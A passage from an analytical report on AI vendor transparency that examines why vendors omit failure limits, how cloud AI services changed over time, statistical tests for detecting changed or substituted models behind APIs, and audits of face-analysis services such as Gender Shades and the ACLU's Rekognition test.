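The amounts at stake could be large. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were awaiting a ruling in their case against OpenAI. Even a hypothetical payment of $100 per work would total about $1.1 billion.

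The evidence that this fear shapes the documents is circumstantial. AIAL found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and Anthropic's summary contains no information about the domains it scraped. But a vendor that names no sites will also omit the disputed ones, so the omission may have nothing to do with the lawsuits. The evidence would be stronger if a vendor listed most of its sites and left out only those whose owners had sued. OpenAI did not mention copyright among its reasons for withholding information in 2023, but a company trying to keep evidence from possible claimants would be unlikely to say so.

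IBM works under the same copyright law and was the only vendor in the 2025 transparency index to name the sources of its licensed data. Wan and colleagues take such differences as a sign that companies largely choose for themselves what to disclose. The differences may also mean that IBM has less to fear from naming its sources.

### Failure limits

Trade secrecy and copyright do little to explain why vendors omit the conditions under which their services fail. Any rival with an account can submit photos of a street at night to an image-labeling service and count the wrong labels, so the vendor protects no secret by leaving out the error rate. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI withheld information about the training data but set out to cover the model's limitations.

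The difficulty of measuring limits better explains why vendors leave them out. If ten conditions might affect an image service, such as darkness, fog and motion blur, and each can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Checking 200 labels for each would mean checking 204,800 labels. Users can ask a language model about anything, so nobody could list all the conditions that might affect it. The error rate also depends on each developer's own material, and a vendor cannot know that one developer's albums are full of concert photos.

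But a vendor can publish something useful without testing every combination. Testing the ten conditions one at a time would take 2,000 labels, and the developer of a photo application could use the result for darkness to decide where to look first. The results would go out of date when the vendor replaced the model, which is a real problem for companies that release several models a year. Vendors can still produce documents on time. OpenAI dated its training summary for GPT-6 Astra one day before it released the model in the EU, and almost all the vendors in the 2025 index had capability results ready at release.

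Capability tests and failure tests both face an endless variety of inputs, yet only a third as many vendors published risk results at release as published capability results. Part of the difference is probably that ready-made benchmarks make capability tests cheaper. Wan and colleagues instead suggest that vendors publish good capability results because they help sell a model, but withhold risk results because they could invite lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks. This is their inference, and vendors have not admitted it. Their risk category is also broad, so it only roughly indicates whether vendors disclose failure limits.

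Fear of lawsuits could also affect how vendors describe a weakness. A general warning may help a vendor in court, because the vendor can argue that the customer knew of the problem, but the customer's lawyer can quote an error rate against the vendor. Vendors would then prefer warnings without numbers, such as Microsoft's statement that embarrassing caption errors occur "on rare occasions". Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern for mitigations, the measures that vendors take against harmful outputs. Eight of the 13 vendors listed their mitigations, but only three disclosed tests of how well these worked.

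Security sometimes justifies withholding information. If AWS published the exact conditions under which its face-liveness check accepts a photograph in place of a person, it would help impostors. That reason does not apply to the accuracy of labels for images taken at night. Even on sensitive subjects, vendors can usually disclose something. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason for other omissions, both describe how they protect their models' weights from theft.

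### Why silence should be expensive

According to a well-known economic argument, sellers should find it hard to stay silent about quality. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, made the argument in separate 1981 papers. If sellers know how good their products are, buyers know that sellers know this, and buyers can check any claim, then buyers will suspect that a silent seller has something to hide. Every seller except the worst will therefore prefer to disclose its quality.

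Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If no seller publishes its quality, buyers expect 50 and pay $50. A seller with a quality of 80 could get $80 by publishing, and every other seller above 50 would also gain. Once those sellers publish, buyers know that the silent ones are between 0 and 50, and pay them only $25. Sellers above 25 then gain by publishing too, which lowers the price of an undocumented product to $12.50, and the process continues down to the bottom of the scale.

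If disclosure costs $10, the process stops earlier. Let *t* be the quality at which a seller is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Sellers with quality between 0 and *t* stay silent, so buyers pay them the average, *t*/2. A seller with quality *t* who publishes keeps *t* − 10. Setting *t* − 10 = *t*/2 gives *t* = 20, so sellers below 20 stay silent and receive $10 each. A seller at 25 would keep $15 after publishing, but a seller at 15 would keep only $5.

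In this model, *t* is always twice the cost of disclosure. Eight of the 13 vendors in the 2025 index, or 62%, earned no points for describing the properties of their training data. For 62% of sellers to stay silent, disclosure would have to cost $31, nearly a third of the price of the best product. Lawsuits and lost trade secrets might cost a vendor that much. These risks also make silence harder to interpret, because even an excellent model may have been trained on books whose use is disputed, and a buyer cannot tell whether its vendor is hiding poor data or a legal problem.

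The argument also fails if buyers cannot verify what sellers tell them. When a seller with a quality of 30 can claim 90 without being caught, sensible buyers ignore all claims and pay everyone $50, so an honest seller gains nothing by publishing. Training data is close to this case because a developer who uses an API cannot inspect the dataset behind it. The theory predicts that the vendor with the least train-test overlap would advertise it, but no vendor in the index adequately disclosed its overlap. Buyers could not have checked such a figure without the training data.

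Error rates are easier to verify, because a developer can test a few hundred examples, but buyers may not notice when a seller leaves them out. If half of buyers don't notice and still pay $50 for an undocumented product, a silent seller receives an average of *t*/4 + 25. If disclosure costs $10, a seller is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when *t* − 10 = *t*/4 + 25, or when *t* is about 47. The table shows how the share of silent sellers changes.

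| Buyers who notice silence | Silent sellers if disclosure is free | Silent sellers if disclosure costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | Only the very worst | 20% |
| Half | 33% | 47% |
| None | 50% | 60% |

Developers can easily miss such an omission. A manual full of tutorials and code samples looks complete, and someone who has never thought about night photographs will not notice that it leaves them out. Even developers who notice an omission can take it as a sign of bad results only if they believe the vendor ran the tests. They cannot tell whether a vendor never tested its speech service on Scottish callers or tested it and disliked the result. Since nobody can test everything, they have to give the vendor the benefit of the doubt in either case.

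### Do business customers get more information?

If attentive buyers get vendors to share information, vendors that sell mainly to businesses should disclose more, and Wan and colleagues found that they do. The researchers classed a vendor as business-focused if it offered an API for its main model but had no consumer app in Google's app store. The four such vendors, AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer, scored on average more than twice as high as vendors with both an API and an app. The four earned around five times as many points as the other vendors for disclosing how they had made their models.

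Wan and colleagues suggest that companies building on a model ask about its data and testing because they take on its risks. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has little use for that information. IBM appeals to these companies by advertising its Granite models as trustworthy and warning that some other models were trained on pirated data.

Four vendors are a small sample, however, and Amazon scored slightly lower than Google and Anthropic, which also serve consumers. Amazon and AI21 Labs already sold to businesses in 2023, yet they scored 12 and 25 in the first edition of the index, well below the average of 37. IBM and Writer may also emphasise openness because they would struggle to compete with OpenAI or Google on capability alone.

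Their openness may also depend on who asks for the information. AIAL could not find the EU training summaries it believes are required for several of IBM's Granite 4 models, or for Palmyra X5, the model behind Writer's high score in the transparency index. AIAL calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and the documents may exist in places it did not look, but business customers would then have trouble finding them too.

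The theory explains the image services less well. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell them to developers, who have good reason to care about errors, yet the limits on Amazon's page in 2019 were mostly file sizes and maximum numbers of faces. One possible reason is that the most influential customers can get answers privately. In 2023 OpenAI planned to share further technical details of GPT-4 with selected outsiders, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes vendors as increasingly sharing information privately. A bank that can get test results under a confidentiality agreement has little reason to press the vendor to publish them, and the developer of a small photo application is unlikely to have enough influence to make the vendor do so.

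## Studies that query the same service over time

A developer who cannot get answers from a vendor can still send the same inputs to the service at intervals and compare the results. This can reveal changes that the vendor never announced or did not notice. It doesn't show whether the results are accurate, because a service can label the same collie as a sheep every week for a year.

### Three vision services in 2018 and 2019

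Cummaudo and colleagues queried Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision and Azure Computer Vision over 11 months, for 13 weeks between April and August 2018 and 17 weeks between November 2018 and March 2019. They used three sets of images: 30 photographs of random scenes that the lead author took in one afternoon, 1,650 photographs from the research group members' own libraries, and 5,000 images from COCO, a public collection used to test image models. A script sent the two larger sets to the services 22 times, about eight days apart.

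The paper calls the services A, B and C to avoid biasing readers, but their terms for labelling suggest which companies run them. The paper gives B's term as "image tagging", which Microsoft uses, and C's as "detect labels", which Amazon uses. Service A is therefore probably Google's.

For each photograph, the researchers compared the label that each service scored with the highest confidence. All three services gave the same top label for one of the 30 images in the smallest set, 2.73% of the set of 1,650 and 4.68% of the set of 5,000. Any two services agreed on between 7% and 21% of the images. For a picture of people talking, two services put "people" first and the third put "conversation", which was not among the first 15 labels from either of the other two. For another picture, the top labels were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon".

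These figures overstate the disagreement. The researchers compared exact words, ignoring only capital letters, so "car" and "automobile" counted as different answers. Two services could also give different but correct labels to a photograph of a carrot and a spoon. Service C's scoring made matches more likely, because it gave several labels the same top score for most images, and a match with any of them counted. It returned seven labels for a cup of hot chocolate, from "food" to "hot chocolate", all at 98.49%. The 3–5% is a poor estimate of how often the services identified the same thing. It is more useful to a developer who is considering changing vendors and whose program searches for particular words.

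Even when the services agreed on a label, their scores could differ widely. All three labelled one photograph "food", with scores of 95%, 84% and 41%. An application with a threshold of 50% would have accepted the label from two of them.

The services differed from each other more than they changed over time. Service A changed its top label for about 270 of the 1,650 photographs (16.19%) and 290 of the 5,000 (5.85%). Cummaudo and colleagues report no such changes for the other two services, and did not check whether A's new labels were better. Services A and C also suddenly changed the capitalisation of their labels, which could break a program that looks for "Dog" and receives "dog".

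Many scores changed slightly while the label stayed the same. For service A, the median change was 0.0000000596, which is the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1. Rounding in the vendor's arithmetic probably caused these changes. A monitoring program that compared complete responses would have flagged about half the images without finding a meaningful change.

The researchers also sent service A a one-pixel white image. The service returned labels including "microwave oven", "sky", "white" and "black", with scores from 51% to 95%. This was one odd input to one service, but it shows that a high score does not guarantee that the image contained enough information to label. Cummaudo and colleagues wanted an error message in such cases, an identifier for the model in every response, and a way to request the model as it stood on a given date.

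### Speech, text and image services from 2020 to 2022

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) later built a much larger collection of repeated queries, *HAPI*, which contains 1,761,417 predictions gathered from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. It covers six tasks, such as recognising spoken commands, judging the sentiment of reviews and labelling images, with three services for each. Unlike the earlier researchers, they used datasets with known correct answers, so they could measure accuracy as well as change. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they tested.

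Accuracy alone can mislead, as shown by the collection of spoken digits, which has 2,000 recordings of people saying a number from 0 to 9. Between 2020 and 2021, the accuracy of IBM's speech service on these recordings rose from 74.7% to 78.0%, or 66 more correct answers. But the service changed 412 of its answers (20.6%). Some changes corrected an error, some introduced one and some replaced one wrong digit with another. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures would have seen a modest improvement, while users whose recordings had worked before might have had trouble.

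Confidence scores also changed independently of accuracy. On recordings where Microsoft's answer stayed the same, the average confidence score rose by about 32 points out of 100 between 2020 and 2021, even though the service's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.1%. An application that sent low-scoring recordings to a human would have sent fewer after the update, although the service was making slightly more mistakes.

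Some services improved. Google's accuracy on the same digits rose from 30.1% to 54.3% in one year. In image labelling, Everypixel, a smaller vendor, lost more than 20 points on COCO while Google gained about one, so a developer who chose Everypixel for its accuracy in 2020 had the less accurate service by 2022. Other services hardly changed. Google's sentiment service scored 86.4% on film reviews in all three years, and Baidu's gave the same answers throughout on four collections.

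The dataset contains only one set of queries a year, so nobody can tell whether a service changed once or ten times in between. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) also excludes one speech collection because it contained duplicate identifiers with different predictions from the same vendor in the same period. That collection accounts for only three of the 63 combinations, too few to overturn the main result. The rates are now old, and are weak evidence of how often these vendors update their services in 2026.

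### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Language models brought the subject to a wider public. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both as fixed snapshots, so the study shows how much consecutive versions differed. It does not show that OpenAI altered a model it had promised to keep fixed. These were some of the results for GPT-4:

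| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and composite numbers told apart | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that ran exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that ran after removal of other text | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions answered correctly through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

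In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that the study proved GPT-4 was getting worse. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while vendors regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. A model may therefore still be able to do something that it no longer does in response to the same prompt.

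Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence came from the prime number test. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, 500 in total. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model classified nearly every number as prime, while the June model classified nearly every number as composite. Because the original test included only primes, this change in the models' usual guess looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

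A later revision of the study included 500 composites, and the March model still scored 84.0%. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it might seem, because many of the composites were easy to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor had used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that called such numbers composite and all others prime would score about 91% on the revised test without checking any harder factors. The June model answered "composite" almost every time and scored close to the 50% it would have got by always giving that answer.

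The programming result supports the objection more directly. The June model usually put formatting marks around its code, so the automatic judge rejected it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June model solved more problems than the March one. With the search program, formatting was a problem for the March model instead. The program could not read that model's answers, even when they were right, because they did not follow the required format.

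Narayanan and Kapoor still thought the changes mattered, because a product can break whether the model has lost ability or only changed its behavior. A developer can strip formatting marks with a few lines of code, but lost ability may require a different model. Developers can't make either repair if they don't know that anything has changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that "the behavior changes without you knowing".

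The study also measured how much answers varied between runs of the same model version. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions changed. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. These repeat runs make it possible to estimate how much of the 27% was due to the update.

### Changes the vendor did not intend

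A model's answers can also get worse even when its version has not changed. Between early August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. According to a status notice that Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*, one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4. Another affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5.

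The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three problems: requests sent to the wrong servers, answers with odd characters or broken code, and a system that too often chose poorer responses. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's summary of Anthropic's postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problems at first looked like normal variation, and that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. One model name can therefore refer to several installations, and a fault may affect only some of them.

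Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had deployed mitigations by September 12 and published a postmortem by September 17. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot check this denial, but Anthropic did confirm that users had reported a real problem.

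*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three changes to Claude Code, a programming assistant built around the company's models. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort to make it respond faster. On March 26 it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so the assistant appeared forgetful. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words. In a later test, that instruction lowered performance on one of the company's evaluations by 3%.

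Anthropic told users about the change in effort within the product, and it had resolved all three problems by April 20. The API was never affected, but the changes reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications. Two developers using the same model could therefore have had different experiences depending on whether they called it directly or through the toolkit.

Both episodes suggest that users' complaints deserve attention even when nobody can reproduce them. Anthropic's own evaluations did not initially show the 2026 problems, and the company took more than a week to confirm the cause of the caching bug, even with access to its servers, code and logs. A developer with a handful of test prompts would have had little chance of finding the cause, and might have struggled to show that anything had changed.

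### How many probes it takes to find a change

If a service normally returns the same answer to the same input, the developer can save its answers to a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and repeat them later. Suppose an update changes a fraction *p* of all answers. The chance that a randomly chosen probe misses the change is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* probes miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one changed answer is therefore

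1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that at least one probe returns a changed answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* probes. That is about 50 for a change as widespread as the 5.85% that Cummaudo and colleagues found, and about 3,000 for a change to one answer in a thousand. If 300 probes all return their old answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the update changed no more than about 1% of answers.

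That confidence applies only to material similar to the probes, so testing with 300 daytime photographs reveals little about how the service handles photographs of concerts at night. The developer should also compare the results the application uses, such as labels and whether each score passes the threshold, rather than the last decimal place of each score.

Probes take little work to examine because a person has to check only the answers that changed. If 12 of 300 labels are different, the person can look at those 12 photographs to see whether the service mostly corrected mistakes or made new ones. The other 288 labels cannot have changed the service's accuracy on this set.

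Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, 20 probes have a 97% chance of encountering it at least once. If it affects 1%, the chance falls to 18%. The developer also has to send the probes while the fault is active and recognise a poor answer.

The formula does not work for text produced by sampling. The March version of GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of opinion questions when they were repeated, so 300 such probes would almost certainly have shown at least one difference even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The developer needs to know whether the answers differ more than they would if the service had not changed.

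### A test for text that varies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples came from the same distribution. One sample comes from the endpoint under test and the other from a reference, which can be a copy of the model on the developer's own computer or, if the model's weights are private, answers saved from the same endpoint months earlier.

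The test begins by comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair it counts the positions at which both texts contain the same character or token. Let *a* be the average count for two answers from the reference, *b* the average for two from the endpoint, and *c* the average for one of each. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

*a* + *b* − 2*c*.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. If instead *a* = 12, *b* = 14 and *c* = 9, the statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. It is positive because answers resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source.

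To check whether 8 could arise by chance, the developer pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets when the grouping is random. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the developer counts it as a difference. When there is no real difference, this method will wrongly find one about once in 20 times.

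Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Others had a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It had much less power to detect the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code even when the prompts were about Wikipedia articles, which suggests that developers may be able to detect some changes their prompts don't directly cover.

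In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, all offering Llama models whose weights Meta had published, and flagged 11 of them. At the 1% false-alarm rate they chose, chance would produce only about 0.3 failures if all 31 endpoints served Meta's weights unaltered. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, so that no company would fail just for using the common 16-bit version. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most flagged endpoints, and Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that would alter the output.

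One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this interest and says the company did not see the results before publication. Other researchers can repeat the audit because the code and Meta's weights are public, and the most expensive test of one endpoint cost $0.93.

A flagged endpoint is different but not necessarily worse. On programming problems, endpoints that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the distance explained only about 39% of the variation, so a developer who gets an alarm still has to check whether the new answers are good enough.

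### Newer tests and their false alarms

Later researchers found that the test could miss real changes and raise false alarms. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues report that the test's statistical power against quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. They also found large distances between installations of the same model and attributed these to differences in the software that runs it.

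In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to a local copy of the model. Each answer is scored by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its words appear. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer should be as likely to rank 5th as 95th among the local ones. Ranks that cluster at one end suggest a different model. The method needs only 100 paid requests, but it also needs 10,000 answers from the local copy, so it works only for models with public weights.

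The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues beat the older one in most comparisons, though neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models. The older test flagged a live endpoint for the model Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. Because the older test compares texts position by position, it found almost no matches. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the older test's flagging rate fell to 21%.

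*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is the most recent likelihood-based test. Honest companies run the same model with different settings for randomness, repetition penalties and hidden default instructions, which tend to make all answers somewhat more or less likely under the model. If a company secretly answers one request in ten with a cheaper model, only some answers will be unusually unlikely. The test therefore adjusts for a shift in the whole batch and counts the answers that remain very unlikely.

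With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, *API-TAIL* raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits for each of 26 honest endpoints. When the main substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the models and settings. TokenRhythm also recalibrated the two older tests to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings, after which neither detected any of these substitutions. The comparison may favor *API-TAIL* because TokenRhythm developed it and adapted the rival tests itself. However, Gao and colleagues' test also detected nothing in a separate check that kept closer to its original sampling.

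Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *KBF*) test closed models with questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often repeats the same wrong answer to such a question, while other models seldom give it. The researchers compared resellers' answers with those from the official endpoint and detected all 155 substitutions by models of the same or a lower price class, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Sixteen controls are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but another 30 under altered settings also produced no false alarms. They then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms.

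| Test | What it compares the endpoint with | Requests per audit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Local model or earlier answers | About 250 | Set at 1% or 5%; a missing space can trigger one |
| Zhu and colleagues | Local model | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | 6–9% with the same model on another graphics chip |
| *API-TAIL* | Local model | 200 | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |
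| Fang and colleagues | Official endpoint | Varies; about $0.67 in total for GPT-6 Astra | None in 16 controls |

These tests serve different purposes, and the one with the fewest false alarms is not always the most useful. *API-TAIL* is designed not to flag a new default instruction, because the company still runs the model it advertises. But one added instruction measurably lowered the quality of Claude Code. Even the missing space, a false alarm for someone investigating fraud, could break a program that expects a space. For a developer who wants to know whether an application will keep working, the best choice is probably Gao and colleagues' test, run with the application's own prompts and answers saved from the same endpoint. Someone who suspects a reseller of supplying a cheaper model needs one of the newer tests.

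The audits of 2024 to 2026 mostly compare an endpoint with a reference at one time, so they show how often companies serve something unexpected but not how often an endpoint changes from month to month. None of them includes repeated queries comparable to HAPI's, which span three years.

### What a fixed version guarantees

Version pinning has improved since Cummaudo and colleagues asked for dated models in 2019. AI as Normal Technology reports that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months in 2023. OpenAI's July 2026 notice gave users of older audio and transcription models six months before the shutdown. Anthropic now promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model's name. These commitments remove the most obvious cause of unannounced changes, which is putting a new model under an old name, but several other causes remain.

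| Cause of a change | Does pinning prevent it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new model under the same name | Yes, if the vendor keeps its promise | An undated name that moves to a newer version |
| A fault in the vendor's servers | No | Claude in August and September 2025 |
| New defaults or instructions in the vendor's tools | No | Claude Code in March and April 2026 |
| A reseller that substitutes another model | No | A possible explanation for the 7 endpoints that Fang and colleagues flagged |
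| Retirement of the model | No, but notice gives time to prepare | OpenAI's audio models in January 2027 |

Users also cannot pin a version of some services, including GPT-6 Astra and Rekognition. Users of Amazon's Nova models have no published commitment to compare with what they observe.

When a vendor does promise a fixed version, developers mostly have to trust that the vendor is keeping the promise. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which model produced an answer, but Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster check based on hidden patterns in a model's reasoning summaries, but the check works only if the vendor takes part.

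A retirement notice gives the date by which developers must move, but not how the replacement will behave on their material. During the weeks when both versions are available, a developer can send the same 300 probes to each on the same day and inspect every answer that differs. This avoids confusing the new model's behaviour with a change in the application or its users. After the shutdown, a developer can compare the new model only with saved answers from the old one. Without them, the developer cannot tell whether a problem reported in the new model also existed in the old one.

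## Controlled tests that found unstated failures

Repeated queries can show that a service has changed, but finding where it fails requires inputs that have known correct answers and differ in only one respect, such as the speaker's accent or the amount of noise in a photograph. If the service makes more errors on one group of inputs than on another, that difference is the likely cause.

Suppose the developer in Glasgow sends a speech service 200 recordings of Scots and 200 of Americans, and the service gets 20% of the Scottish recordings and 10% of the American ones wrong. The standard error of the 10-point gap is

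√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points, so the true gap probably lies between 3 and 17 points. That is enough to show that the Scottish recordings fare worse. But if the Scots also had cheaper microphones, the developer cannot tell how much of the gap comes from their accents.

A controlled test can reveal a failure, but it does not show whether the vendor had already warned of it. Checking that requires reading the documentation from the time, which not every researcher did.

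### Faces from six parliaments

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three services that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, in April and May 2017. Light-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing collections of test faces, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

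| Faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall rate of 6.3% amounts to about 80 errors. Some 56 of them were on darker-skinned women, who made up only 21% of the collection. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of a given verdict that is right. The numbers only add up as the share of each group's faces that a service got wrong.)

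Portraits from some African parliaments were of lower quality than the Nordic ones, which could have produced the same pattern, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately examined the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else, so image quality is unlikely to explain the gap. Skin colour may not fully explain it either, because it may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. None of the vendors identified that data in their descriptions.

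Developers could not have learned of these differences from the documentation. None of the three vendors reported its accuracy on an existing benchmark for the task. Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Both statements would be equally true of a service that misclassified one in a hundred darker-skinned women and one that misclassified one in three. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter faces and as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so its customers could have sent low-scoring faces to a person for review.

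### What the vendors did about it

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before the public release. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on August 21, 2018 and added two vendors, Amazon and the smaller company Kairos.

All three original vendors had improved, most of all on darker-skinned women. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

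Public naming appears to have worked, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. It is more telling that vendors that had published no figures for these groups could cut the errors sharply within about six months once somebody else had measured them.

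Amazon disputed the findings in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Matt Wood, general manager of AI at AWS, objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not stated their confidence threshold. He also pointed out that they had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, and not facial recognition, which matches one face to another.

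Rekognition had indeed changed between the test in August 2018 and the dispute in January 2019. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018) describes an update released on November 21, 2018. The results are therefore a poor guide to the service in January 2019, but the update does not show that they were wrong for customers in August. The distinction between analysis and recognition is sound and limits what the study implies about police searches, but it is no defence of the sex labels, which Amazon also sold.

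The researchers took whichever label had the higher score, as an application without its own threshold would. Wood reported that AWS had tested the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. The post includes no error rate for any group, so readers cannot compare the two tests.

### The Rekognition threshold dispute

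Amazon had made the argument about thresholds six months earlier, in a dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). When Rekognition searches a collection for a face, it gives each candidate a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. In July 2018, in a test that cost $12.33, the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the service and searched for every member of Congress using the default matching settings. According to the ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, the service matched 28 members with other people's arrest photographs.

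The default threshold was 80%. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that this was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that the company guided police to use at least 95%. The next day Amazon recommended 99%. The table lists Amazon's figures from before and after the test.

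| Date | Where the figure appeared | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Amazon's joint blog post with an Oregon sheriff's office on searching arrest photographs | 85% |
| July 2018 | Rekognition's default setting | 80% |
| July 2018 | Example of "Face-Based User Verification" on Amazon's website | 80% |
| July 26, 2018 | Amazon spokesperson, on police use | At least 95% |
| July 27, 2018 | Amazon blog post, on police use | 99% |
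| Early 2019 | Rekognition's documentation, on police use | 99%, with lower settings allowed in some cases |

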